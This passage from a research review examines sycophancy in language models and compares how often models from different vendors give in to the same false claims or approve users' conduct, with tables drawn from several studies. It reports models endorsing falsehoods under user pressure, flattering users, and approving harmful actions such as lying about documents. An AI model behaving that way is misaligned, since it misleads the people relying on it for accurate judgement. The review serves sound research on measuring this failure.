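Goel and colleagues applied this to 130 models and two collections of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its own group. More accurate models had clearly higher CAPA on both collections and within individual subjects. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so Goel and colleagues concluded that difficulty doesn't explain much of the trend. The trend was stronger among models further trained to follow instructions.

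A weakness of CAPA is that it can rise just because models become more confident. Suppose two identical models assign a probability of 0.7 to the correct option and 0.1 to each of three wrong ones on every question. They score 0, because their observed and expected agreement are both 0.52. If stronger models are also more confident, some of the increase in CAPA could come from confidence. Goel and colleagues report consistent trends with alternative measures, so confidence probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

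### Evidence from newer models

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested much newer models as judges. Each judge picked the better of two responses, and a choice that differed from the reference label counted as an error. One test used 400 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for judges, and the other used 300 pairs from a safety dataset.

| Judges | Accuracy, RewardBench | Error correlation, RewardBench | Accuracy, safety data | Error correlation, safety data |
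|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 65% | 0.29 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 65% | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 71% | 0.60 |

On RewardBench, the link between accuracy and correlation still looks strong. In the safety data, however, the three models from different vendors were only slightly more accurate than the small ones, but their errors were about twice as correlated. Accuracy on the test therefore can't fully explain the correlation. The three models may have similar standards for a good response that differ from those behind the labels, in which case some of their "errors" are shared disagreements with the labellers.

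The RewardBench figures also show that a higher correlation doesn't necessarily mean more joint failures. If each of the three strongest judges errs on 8% of pairs, the formula from Gorbett and colleagues gives a joint failure rate of about 4.8% for any two of them. For two small models that each err on 34%, it gives about 16%. The strong judges therefore fail together less than a third as often. But when one strong judge fails, the other also fails about 60% of the time, compared with 47% for the small models.

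Hossain and colleagues tried to remove the effect of difficulty by using the small models' errors to estimate how hard each pair was. The average correlation between strong judges barely changed on RewardBench (0.465 to 0.467) and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on the safety data. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the errors of strong and small models correlated at only 0.07 on RewardBench. The small models' errors were therefore a poor guide to what the strong models found hard, and adjusting for them could hardly have changed the result.

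Models and people also find different questions difficult. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) compared AI systems and humans on questions that require searching a collection of documents. Agreement (kappa) was about 0.4 to 0.6 between systems of similar ability, but only 0.06 to 0.24 between systems and people, despite similar overall accuracy. On that task, a person would be a more independent check on a model than another model of similar ability.

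Correlations are even higher in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Part of this correlation arises because the error is the difference between the prediction and the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. For example, two forecasters who give every coin toss a 50% chance of heads have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any mistake. This also affects human forecasters, but their figures come from earlier research, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

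Newer results also confirm that sharing a vendor adds little to the correlation between models' errors. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared 15 models from nine families. Errors correlated at 0.53 within families and 0.46 between them on a mix of easier tests, and at 0.40 and 0.38 on MMLU-Pro. On RewardBench, Hossain and colleagues found correlations of 0.40 between Gemini models and 0.42 between strong models from different vendors.

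The format of the question can matter more. Chen gave a larger pool of models graduate-level science questions, first with options and then without. With options, there was practically no question that every model missed. Without them, every model was wrong on 10 of the same 79 questions, an all-wrong rate of 12.7%. Average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%. With many models and only a few options, at least one is likely to land on the right answer, sometimes by luck. People rarely give an assistant a list of options, so multiple-choice tests may understate how often every assistant would be wrong. (The all-wrong rate doesn't require the models to give the same wrong answer.)

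### Consequences for judging and hiring

Shared errors distort scores when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues used a judge model's own answers as the answer key and compared the resulting scores with the true scores. Judges overrated models that were less accurate than they were, especially those from the same vendor or with the same architecture, and underrated models that were more accurate.

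To see why, suppose a judge is right on 80% of questions and a weaker model on 60%, all of which the judge also gets right. Both are wrong on 20% of questions. If they choose the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the judge marks another 12% of the weaker model's answers as correct, raising that model's score from 60% to 72%. A stronger model loses points because the judge rejects its correct answers on questions the judge gets wrong.

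Goel and colleagues found a similar bias when judges marked free-text answers as right or wrong. Nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after a correction for the graded model's accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version. The same bias could hide sycophantic failures, because a grading model that makes the same mistake as the user will pass a reply that endorses the mistake.

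Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring. They had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations by hand. In one simulation, each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for a job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, around 20% got none. Not all of those rejections were necessarily mistakes, since some résumés may have suited none of the jobs.

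A second simulation limited each firm to one hire and let applicants choose between offers. It supported Peng and Garg's prediction that applicants who find work get jobs they like better when all firms use the same model. Firms were worst at hiring the best applicants when they all shared one model. They did best with the latest models from five vendors, which were more correlated than a random selection but accurate enough to outweigh the loss of diversity.

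The simulation also shows that correlation reduces the benefit of applying for more jobs. When firms ranked applicants at random, applying for 30 jobs instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to be hired. When all firms used the same model, the additional applications made an applicant only about twice as likely to be hired.

### Similar answers to open-ended requests

Many requests to assistants have no correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models' responses to such requests are, using 100 open-ended prompts from real conversations. They tested more than 70 models, reported 25 in detail and collected 50 responses from each model to every prompt. They converted each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how close the lists were, on a scale where 1 means identical meaning.

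The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different vendors, scored 0.81 and used some of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case. Jiang and colleagues found that the 50 most similar responses to a prompt came from about eight different models on average, although all 50 could have come from one model if each had its own distinct style.

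Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these figures lack a fair baseline. Jiang and colleagues had compared their results with pairs of responses to unrelated prompts, whose similarity is only about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, close to the bottom of the range that Jiang and colleagues found between models. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same prompt.

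Some of the similarity remains, since pairs of responses to the same prompt in the original data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the responses used a river. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither team collected a usable set of human responses, so it isn't known whether people's answers would vary more.

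Similar open-ended answers are also poor evidence of shared errors. Tieman and Markou compared models' responses to open-ended prompts, then checked whether models with similar responses also chose the same wrong answers on ten other tests. After controlling for accuracy, they found that similarity in meaning predicted little or none of the overlap in wrong answers. Similarity in structure, measured by how well two texts compress together, modestly predicted it.

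### From shared errors to sycophancy

These results suggest that if a user's false claim matches the wrong answer that many models tend to give anyway, assistants from several vendors may well endorse it without deferring to the user. Tests that follow the strict definition of sycophancy exclude such claims.

Two assistants can therefore both agree with a user's false claim because they share the misconception or because they both defer to the user. Suppose that both hold the user's misconception on 4 of 100 false claims. They would answer the other 96 correctly without pressure, but each gives in on 20% of them, independently of the other. Both will agree with the user on about 7.8 claims, made up of the 4 misconceptions and 3.8 where both give in. Each assistant endorses 23.2 claims in total, so if their endorsements were independent, they would both endorse about 5.4. The excess comes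 entirely from the shared misconceptions, because the assistants' deference is uncorrelated.

Two models that share no misconceptions and answer every question correctly when asked neutrally could still give in to the same users on the same claims. The tests above would not detect this correlation. They also don't show whether a model gives in more easily when it was already somewhat likely to give the user's answer without pressure, though this seems likely.

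## Experiments in which a user pushes the same false claim on many models

The experiments below test whether assistants give in to the same false claims. Researchers wrote the user's side of each conversation in advance, including the false claims, and sent it word for word to models from several vendors.

### One script for eight vendors

*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) reports the most useful of these experiments for comparing vendors. It tested one model from each of eight developers on the same 200 items. In each conversation, the user only asks a question in the first turn, then pushes a particular answer more and more directly over the next three. For example, the user asks at what temperature water boils at standard pressure, then insists that it is 110°C.

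Each item was tested under 13 kinds of pressure. One was plain repetition. Eight added a fallacious argument, such as a claim to expertise or to popular agreement, and four added an emotion, such as despair. Only the sentence before each push changed from one kind to another.

Two stronger models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, judged every reply. Three people labelled a sample, and their majority label matched the judges' label on 118 of the 120 replies where the judges agreed. The main measure is the share of conversations in which the tested model's last reply endorses the user's answer, excluding conversations in which the model gave that answer before the user mentioned it.

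The table gives this share for five of the task types, measured with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off. Anchored facts have a known answer that the model can check in one step. Deep puzzles are logic puzzles in which several clues together rule out the user's answer. Unknowable quantities include the exact number of stars in a named galaxy. Contested policies include abortion and gun control. Personal choices are between two reasonable options, such as a warm bath and a slow walk.

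| Model | Anchored facts | Deep puzzles | Unknowable quantities | Contested policy | Personal choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 1.0% | 57.8% | 1.6% | 6.6% | 94.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3.1% | 55.3% | 24.6% | 51.4% | 97.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.7% | 13.3% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 94.7% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 3.6% | 35.9% | 2.0% | 8.5% | 61.5% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.9% | 28.1% | 35.6% | 2.3% | 99.5% |
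| Grok-4.3 | 0.0% | 10.5% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 38.6% |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 0.5% | 19.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0.4% | 12.5% | 0.7% | 16.8% | 91.0% |
| All eight | 1.3% | 29.7% | 8.0% | 13.1% | 77.0% |

The type of task matters more here than the model. Yang and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the odds that a model ends up endorsing the user's answer. Its predictors were the task type, the model, the class of pressure (plain, fallacious or emotional) and the interactions between them. They measured how well it fitted with McFadden's R²,

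R² = 1 − ln L(regression) / ln L(regression with no predictors)

where L is the likelihood of the observed outcomes. This is 0 if the predictors don't help and 1 if they predict every outcome with certainty. The full regression scored 0.523. Removing task type cost 0.485, removing the model's identity cost 0.139 and removing the class of pressure cost only 0.009.

These values add up to more than 0.523 because each one includes the factor's interactions with the others, so they are not shares of a total. They also depend on the benchmark, and one that asks about both the capital of France and the choice between a bath and a walk is bound to give task type a large role. Still, the eight models behave similarly at the two extremes. None gives way on more than 4% of anchored facts, and all give way most often on personal choices.

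### How much overlap the task types alone would produce

A common profile is enough to make failures coincide, for the same reason that item difficulty is. Yang and colleagues don't report how often two models fail together, but their pooled rates allow a rough estimate (the author's calculation, not theirs). Suppose a third of a user's claims are anchored facts, a third are deep puzzles and a third are personal choices. Suppose also that each of two models fails at the pooled rate for each type, and that within a type their failures are independent. Then

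average failure rate = (0.013 + 0.297 + 0.770) / 3 = 36%

joint failure rate = (0.013² + 0.297² + 0.770²) / 3 = 22.7%

conditional failure rate = 22.7% / 36% = 63%

The second model fails on 36% of all items, but on about 63% of those that the first model fails on. The correlation between their failures is 0.42, even though the failures are independent within each task type.

The pooled rates hide large differences between models. With each model's own rates, the average over all 28 pairs is still about 63%, but the pairs vary widely. Grok-4.3 would fail on 27% of the items that MiniMax-M3 fails on, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash would fail on 92% of those that GPT-5.6-Luna fails on. (Their ordinary failure rates on this mix are 16% and 52%.)

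They also hide differences between items of the same type, which probably makes the estimate too low. GLM-5.2 gives way on 13.2% of deep puzzles that take four clues to refute and 66.7% of those that take eight, compared with 5.3% and 63.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On an equal mix of the two kinds, DeepSeek would give way on 34% of all puzzles but 54% of those on which GLM does, even if the models' failures were independent among puzzles with the same number of clues.

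A more serious problem is that personal choices account for 87% of the joint failures in the estimate, and many of these are hardly failures. For example, a model that first suggests a walk and then supports a user who would rather have a bath does no harm. If the estimate includes only facts and deep puzzles, in equal shares, the average failure rate drops to 15.5%, and the rate for a second model when the first has failed drops to 28.5%. That is still nearly twice the average, but the 63% figure doesn't measure the chance that two assistants confirm the same falsehood.

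### Claims that a model cannot check

Yang and colleagues explain the difference between facts and puzzles by how much work it takes to verify the user's claim. For a puzzle, they measure this work as the smallest number of clues that together contradict the user's answer, which they calculated exactly with a constraint solver. They then asked two questions about each of 12 puzzles, using the same list of clues for both. In the shallow version, a single clue contradicts the user's answer, while in the deep version it takes 4, 8, 12 or 16 clues.

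Together, the eight models gave way 6.4% of the time when one clue was enough to solve the puzzle and 48.0% of the time when 12 or 16 were needed. Every model gave way more often on puzzles that needed more clues, by between 7.3 and 43.1 percentage points, but the sharp increase came at different points. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave way on most puzzles at eight clues, while Claude-Sonnet-5 and Qwen3.5-397B stayed near zero until twelve, where they reached about 30%. Claude-Sonnet-5 would therefore catch most of GLM-5.2's failures at eight clues and noticeably fewer at twelve.

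Difficulty of checking is not the same as difficulty of solving. Yang and colleagues also used systems of up to eight linear equations, which are laborious to solve but easy to check, because substituting the user's numbers into a single equation is usually enough to expose them. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6-Luna solved none of these systems, yet it endorsed the user's wrong solution in only 1.2% of its final replies. (It did so at some point in 27.6% of conversations and then usually withdrew, so final replies understate what a user might see along the way.)

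Most capitulation on deep puzzles comes from models that don't know the answer. Yang and colleagues classified each puzzle separately for each model. A puzzle counted as solvable if the model's first answer was right in at least 80% of the other 12 conditions, and as unsolvable if it was right in at most 20%. Models gave way in 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they could solve and in 35.5% of those about puzzles they couldn't. When a model happened to state the right answer to a puzzle it usually got wrong, it was no less likely to give way, doing so 38.6% of the time.

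The overlap between two models' failures on these puzzles therefore depends largely on whether they can solve the same ones. Suppose each model can solve half of them and gives way at the two rates above (again the author's calculation). If they can solve the same half, the second model fails on 33% of the puzzles that the first fails on. If their abilities are unrelated, it fails on 20%, its overall rate. If each can solve exactly the puzzles that the other can't, it fails on 6%. Models' errors overlap even when no user pushes a false claim, so the first case is probably closest to the truth.

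In 194 of the 1,248 conversations about deep puzzles (15.5%), the model gave the user's wrong answer before the user had mentioned it, so pressure from the user did not cause that agreement.

Other researchers also separate deference from uncertainty. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) divide conformity into a sycophantic part and a part that comes from the model's own uncertainty. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) measured how settled a model's opinion was before anyone pushed it. They gave eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google 240 short accounts of someone's behaviour, and asked each model 21 times whether the behaviour was wrong. They then compared each model's answers with and without a user who was fairly confident of the opposite verdict.

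The user's opinion moved answers by about 40 percentage points more on accounts where the model had been noticeably divided than on those where all 21 answers agreed. So a model gives in more easily when it was already somewhat likely to give the user's answer. If two vendors' models are undecided about the same questions, a user can sway both. But uncertainty explains only part of the effect. Accounts where a model's answers all agreed were the majority, and they still produced about half of the total effect in the three models that users' opinions moved most.

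Mathematical proofs are also hard to check. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2026) tested 11 models on competition problems altered so that the statements to be proved were false. The best model, GPT-5, went along with the false statement 29% of the time. Such averages don't show whether the models accepted the same false theorems.

### What reasoning changes

If models give way because they can't check a claim, letting them work it out should help. Yang and colleagues ran Claude-Sonnet-5 and GPT-5.6-Luna again with reasoning at its maximum. Claude's share of deep puzzles solved before any pressure rose from 69.9% to 100%, and GPT's from 24.4% to 98.1%. Neither model then gave way in a single conversation about a puzzle or a system of equations, out of 548 for Claude and 648 for GPT. Two models that never fail can't fail together, so on these items reasoning removes the overlap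 completely. (Claude ran out of space on some of the largest problems, and those replies don't count either way.)

The effect on personal choices was much smaller. Claude's endorsement rate fell from 44.2% to 25.2%, while GPT's barely moved, from 91.0% to 89.6%.

Reasoning is also less reliable when the answer depends on a fact. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, three models (Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao) answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" to 12,165 questions taken from Chinese web searches. When the user stated a false belief, reasoning made all three more likely to switch from "uncertain" to the user's wrong answer. With reasoning on, Qwen did so for 56.1% of the questions it had been uncertain about and Doubao for 39.8%. On questions the models had answered correctly, reasoning made Qwen more likely to switch to the user's answer, but DeepSeek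 and Doubao less likely.

A likely reason for the contrast is that a logic puzzle contains all the information needed to solve it, while a factual question requires outside knowledge, and the models in the Chinese test weren't allowed to search the web. Longer reasoning can't supply a fact that a model never learned, but it seems to make the model less likely to answer "I don't know."

### Where there is nothing to check

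Models from different vendors differ most on questions that have no checkable answer. Yang and colleagues attribute this to guardrails, meaning trained rules that a model would break by agreeing with the user. Endorsing one side of a contested policy breaks a neutrality rule, and giving an exact figure for something nobody has measured breaks a truthfulness rule, but no such rule applies to a personal choice.

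On contested policy, Grok-4.3 ends up endorsing the user's position in 0.4% of conversations and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 51.4%. Of the 28 pairs of models, 23 differ by more than chance would explain. On personal choices, the rates range from 38.6% for Grok-4.3 to 99.5% for Gemini-3-Flash.

Rates this extreme bound how often two models both endorse the user's view, whether or not their responses are independent, provided that the rates also hold for the conversations that count for both models. Grok and DeepSeek can't both endorse the user's policy position in more than 0.4% of conversations, however similar their training. Gemini and DeepSeek must both endorse the user's personal choice in at least 97.4%. If these results carry over to weightier decisions, someone planning to resign or avoid a friend could therefore get very different advice depending on which assistant they ask for a second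 opinion.

A model's rank also changes with the kind of question. Gemini gives way more than any other model on unknowable quantities (35.6%) but rarely on policy (2.3%). GPT-5.6-Luna shows the reverse pattern, giving way on 0.7% of questions about unknowable quantities and 16.8% of those about policy. If their failures were independent within each kind, both models would fail on only 0.3% of items in an equal mix, about a fifth of the product of their average rates. This illustrates the negative covariance in Littlewood and Miller's model. But Gemini and Grok would both fail on just 0.06% of items in the same mix, because Grok almost never gives way on either kind.

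### Sixty models in nine situations

Yang and colleagues tested only one model from each vendor, so they couldn't tell whether a behavior was typical of the vendor or specific to that model. In *Conduct Under Pressure*, Parikh (2026) tested 60 models from 13 vendors, released over about three years. Each model was tested in scenes where a user pressures it for four turns. In one, the user insists that 5 × 9 is 54. In others, the user wants a doctor's note for a sick day they didn't take, or encouragement to quit their job and become a day trader. A model "folds" if it gives up a position that Parikh decided in advance it should keep.

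Newer and more capable models fold less often. The rank correlation between a model's fold rate and its score on a public index of AI capability was −0.64 on the first three scenes and −0.69 on six further scenes. Newness and capability are so closely linked that Parikh couldn't tell which one matters. *PARROT* (Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025) found a similar pattern when a supposed authority asserted a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Among its 22 models, GPT-5 followed the authority 4% of the time, the older GPT-4 80% and a small Qwen model 94%.

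Differences in fold rate between vendors were statistically significant on the second set of scenes but not on the first. Parikh measured them with η², the share of the variation in fold rates that lies between vendors rather than within them. It was 0.27 on the first set and 0.44 on the second. With so few models per vendor, randomly shuffled vendor labels would give about 0.16. On the second set, Anthropic's models folded in 7% of conversations, xAI's in 12%, OpenAI's in 38%, Google's in 44% and Meta's in 58%.

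Much of that difference comes from one scene, and without it η² falls to 0.30. In this scene, the user is leaving nursing school in the last semester to run an online craft shop and asks the model to be happy for them. 83% of conversations end in a fold. Typically the model warns the user twice and then apologises for the warnings. In an additional analysis, 87% of the folds on this scene took back a warning without endorsing the plan. Parikh accepts that many readers would find this reasonable.

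The fold rates for the six later scenes, which are 7%, 12%, 18%, 41%, 45% and 83% (34% on average), also show how much the models' failures overlap. If 83% of the models fold on a scene, then both models fold in about 83% × 83%, or 69%, of randomly picked pairs, whether or not the models fail independently. Across the six scenes, when one model in a random pair folds, the other folds on the same scene about 53% of the time, compared with the ordinary rate of 34% (author's calculation). Without the nursing scene, the figures are about 33% and 25%. Most of these pairs combine models from different vendors.

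The newest models fail less often, but their failures can be more alike. All nine OpenAI models released in 2026 gave in both times on the nursing scene, and seven of them gave in on none of the other five scenes, so those seven failed in exactly the same place. Anthropic's recent models had not given in on any scene until Claude Opus 5.5, which gave in both times on the nursing scene and once on another.

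For the six later scenes, Parikh tried eight candidates on eleven models and kept only those on which the models split. This makes shared failure harder to find. A scene on which every model folded would have been the clearest case, and the rule would have removed it. The two scenes Parikh removed were easy ones. The models held firm in 18 of 20 conversations on one and in all 20 on the other. Dropping easy scenes raises the average fold rate, and with it the joint failure rate, but it also makes the remaining scenes more alike in difficulty, which lowers the correlation. The rule also favours scenes on which vendors differ, which may partly explain the stronger vendor effect in the second set.

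### Why studies disagree about what matters most

Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, found that the model mattered more than the question, almost the opposite of what Yang and colleagues concluded. They used 2,052 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. After a model answered correctly, they showed it an argument for a wrong option, with no sign that a user disagreed. Across seven models, the share of correct answers abandoned ranged from 17.5% for a Qwen model to 97.3% for a small Llama model. When the arguments came from other models, the identity of the model being challenged explained 76.7% of the variance in these rates, compared with 12.0% for the source of the argument and 9.3% for the question's subject.

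The two studies are compatible because each result depends on the range of models and questions tested. Yang and colleagues compared eight fairly similar models on very different tasks. Nikeghbal and colleagues compared very different models, some of them small, on a single format, and only on questions that each model had already answered correctly. Choosing between large commercial assistants is closer to the comparison Yang and colleagues made.

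The question's subject still mattered in the second study. Averaged over the models, arguments overturned 20.9% of correct answers in elementary mathematics and 80.8% in moral disputes. The models tested in PARROT were also relatively robust in elementary mathematics and weakest on international law and general knowledge about the world. Nikeghbal and colleagues suggest that mathematical answers are easier to verify, which fits the results from the puzzles.

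The researchers also tested whether the same arguments work on many models. When they used the argument that had changed the most models' answers to each question, the average share of abandoned answers rose from 50.2% to 61.5%. Some of this increase was guaranteed, because they chose the arguments for their success against these seven models and then reported the result for the same seven. The increase is therefore weaker evidence of shared weak points than it appears. A fair test would use models that had no part in the selection.

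The kind of pressure can also matter more than Yang and colleagues' figure of 0.009 implies. In all 13 of their conditions, the user states the answer they want. Huang and Zhang compared this with challenges that name no answer, such as saying that the model's answer doesn't seem right. The models' sycophancy rankings were similar across different wordings of a stated opinion (average rank correlation 0.82) and across different challenges (0.88), but the correlation between the two kinds of pressure was −0.01. Which models are most sycophantic therefore depends on whether the user names an answer, and an overlap measured under one kind of pressure may not hold under the other.

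Models that give in to pushback at similar average rates can still differ in which kinds of pushback work on them. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that a Qwen and a Llama model abandoned correct answers under pushback at nearly the same rate, 41.8% and 43.1%. But different kinds of pushback worked best on each model, and when two of the kinds were compared, the difference was significant in both models but in opposite directions.

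### The count that is still missing

Yang and colleagues, Parikh, and Nikeghbal and colleagues each tested several vendors' models on the same items, but none reports how often models from two particular vendors give in on the same items. Parikh comes closest, with a chart of every model's result on every scene, but nine scenes are too few to say much about any one pair.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, compared models item by item, but the models all came from the same pretrained Llama model, released by Meta with 70 billion parameters. Different developers trained it further to make the assistants Tülu-3, Hermes-3 and Meta's own version. Huang and Cai ranked 240 items by how much a user's contrary opinion changed each assistant's answer, and compared the top fifth of each list (48 items). Tülu-3's list shared about 24 items with the list from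 one of the other assistants, compared with about 10 expected by chance. It shared 43 with the list from an earlier version of Tülu-3.

If the top fifth of each list counted as failures, the correlation would be about 0.38, a real but modest overlap for models built on the same base. On one moral account, the chance that the 8-billion-parameter Hermes-3 would change its verdict rose from 12% to 94% after a contrary opinion. For Meta's model of the same size, it rose only from 49% to 60%. Huang and Cai wrote the model's first answer themselves and used both possible verdicts in turn, so a change could be an improvement, and these figures don't measure only capitulation to false claims. Failures might overlap less among models from unrelated vendors, since they don't share a base, or more, if the vendors train them in similar ways.

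Yang and colleagues' published averages narrow the possibilities for some kinds of question. The table shows what these averages imply for Claude-Sonnet-5 and GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning (calculated for this report).

| Task type | Claude gives way | GPT gives way | Both, if independent | Both, possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchored facts | 0.5% | 0.4% | under 0.01% | 0–0.4% |
| Deep puzzles | 19.2% | 12.5% | 2.4% | 0–12.5% |
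| Contested policy | 2.3% | 16.8% | 0.4% | 0–2.3% |
| Personal choices | 44.2% | 91.0% | 40.2% | 35.2–44.2% |

Counting the cases where both models give way would add little for facts or personal choices, where the range of possible overlap is already narrow. It would add most for deep puzzles, where the averages are consistent with anything from no overlap to Claude giving way on every puzzle where GPT does.

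The transcripts and labels that accompany Yang and colleagues' paper are enough to make this count. The table would need a row for each pair of models on each task type. Each row would give the number of conversations that count for both models, and how many of those ended with both giving in, only the first, only the second, or neither. The joint and conditional failure rates and the correlation can all be calculated from these numbers.

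Each item also appears in 13 conversations per model, so analysts could estimate how often each model gives way on that item. Averaging the product of the two models' rates across items gives the overlap expected from item difficulty alone. A higher observed overlap would mean that the models also respond alike to particular kinds of pressure.

The strict form of sycophancy, in which a model gives up an answer it knows, would be harder to study this way. The models gave way in a total of only 11 of 310 conversations about deep puzzles they could reliably solve, far too few to compare pairs of models. There are also only 12 deep puzzles, so one unusual puzzle could change the result for a pair. The records from Nikeghbal and colleagues are also public and cover many more questions and many more abandoned correct answers. Analysts could select the questions that two models both answered correctly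 and on which both faced the same argument, then count how often that argument changed both answers.

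## Real users' posts and conversations shown to several companies' models

In the experiments above, researchers wrote the user's messages. Real people who want approval seldom keep repeating a plainly false claim, such as that water boils at 110°C. More often they describe a quarrel, a plan or a discovery from their own side, without stating the belief that needs correcting. Several teams have therefore shown real people's writing to models from different companies, using material that ranges from single posts to long conversations that had already gone wrong.

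### Approval of people's conduct

In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from seven vendors on 3,027 advice questions, each paired with a human reply. They also used 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had blamed the poster in all 2,000. Another 3,777 statements contain an assumption that may be unfounded, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me".

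GPT-4o judged whether each reply validated the user's perspective, avoided clear guidance or accepted the user's framing of the problem. On the advice questions, models validated the user in 72% of replies, compared with 22% for people. Models accepted the user's framing in 88% of replies, compared with 60% for people.

A model that clears someone whom Reddit blames may simply have laxer standards than Reddit. To separate moral opinion from deference, Cheng, Yu and colleagues took 1,591 conflicts in which readers had cleared the poster and had GPT-4o retell each one from the other party's side. A model that tells both parties they are not at fault is applying no consistent standard. On average, the models did this in 48% of conflicts. (The retelling may make some wrongdoers sound more reasonable than they were, which would inflate the figure.)

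The table shows eight of the 11 models. The first two columns give percentage points above the human rate, and the last two are plain rates.

| Model | Validates, advice questions | Validates, posters at fault | Accepts doubtful assumptions | Clears both parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | +54 | +45 | 82% | 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | +52 | −1 | 78% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | +56 | +76 | 84% | 40% |
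| GPT-5 | +44 | +45 | 95% | 22% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +56 | +51 | 81% | 67% |
| Mistral Small 24B | +47 | +47 | 89% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +51 | +43 | 79% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +29 | +71 | 94% | 62% |

No model scores low on every measure. Gemini validates posters at fault about as often as people do, but its validation rate on advice questions is 52 points higher than theirs. Qwen is the least validating model on advice questions but one of the most validating when the poster is at fault. The validation scores also partly measure warmth, which Isley and colleagues showed can be mistaken for sycophancy. The last column avoids that problem because the models could answer only with a verdict.

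Approving of what someone did is a narrower failure than validating their feelings. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured approval for the same 11 models. Among replies that explicitly approved or disapproved of the user's action, they calculated the share that approved. On the advice questions, the human rate was 39%. An earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), gives each model's rate, from 77% for a small Mistral model to 94% for DeepSeek. The average is 87%, so the "48% more" in the published paper is a gap in percentage points. The models' rate is more than twice the human one.

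The models judged 2,000 posters chosen because readers had blamed them, so the human baseline is 0%. On average, the models cleared 51% of these posters. A third test used 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as lying about when documents were sent. The models approved of 47% on average, and approval varied much more between vendors, from 22% for Qwen and 25% for Gemini to 57% for GPT-5 and 71% for DeepSeek.

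### Joint approval without correlation

The models accept doubtful assumptions so often that a second assistant will almost certainly repeat the first one's mistake in many cases. The two lowest acceptance rates among the 11 models are 78% and 79%, so any two models must both accept the user's assumption in at least 57% of cases, even with the least possible overlap. Correlation makes little difference here because the models push back in so few cases. Claude and GPT-5 would both accept the assumption in 78% of cases if their failures were independent, and in 82% if their failures overlapped perfectly.

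In the both-parties test, Claude and Gemini each clear both parties in 15% of conflicts. The two models would both do so in about 2% of conflicts if their failures were independent, and in 15% if they failed on the same conflicts. Neither paper reports the actual overlap.

The approval rates from Cheng, Lee and colleagues look as if they would guarantee overlap too, but they don't. Most replies took no explicit position on the user's action, and the researchers left these out, so each model's rate covers a different set of questions. DeepSeek and GPT-5 approved in 94% and 91% of the replies that took a position, but in only about 40% and 39% of all replies to the advice questions. They could both approve of the same 39% of questions, or of none. On the harmful actions, GPT-5 took an explicit position on only 502 statements and approved of 284, or about 4% of all its replies. No other model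 could join it in explicit approval more often than that. (Silence can be a kind of approval, for instance when a model helps with a plan without comment, but human annotators couldn't reliably tell that apart from neutrality.)

### Why two benchmarks rank the same vendors in opposite orders

Differences between the tasks may partly explain Gemini's opposite rankings on SycEval and ELEPHANT. On SycEval (Fanous et al., 2025), a model fails if it changes its answer during an argument about mathematics or medicine. ELEPHANT mostly scores a model's first reply to a personal post. A blunt model that gives way when challenged will therefore do well on ELEPHANT and badly on SycEval.

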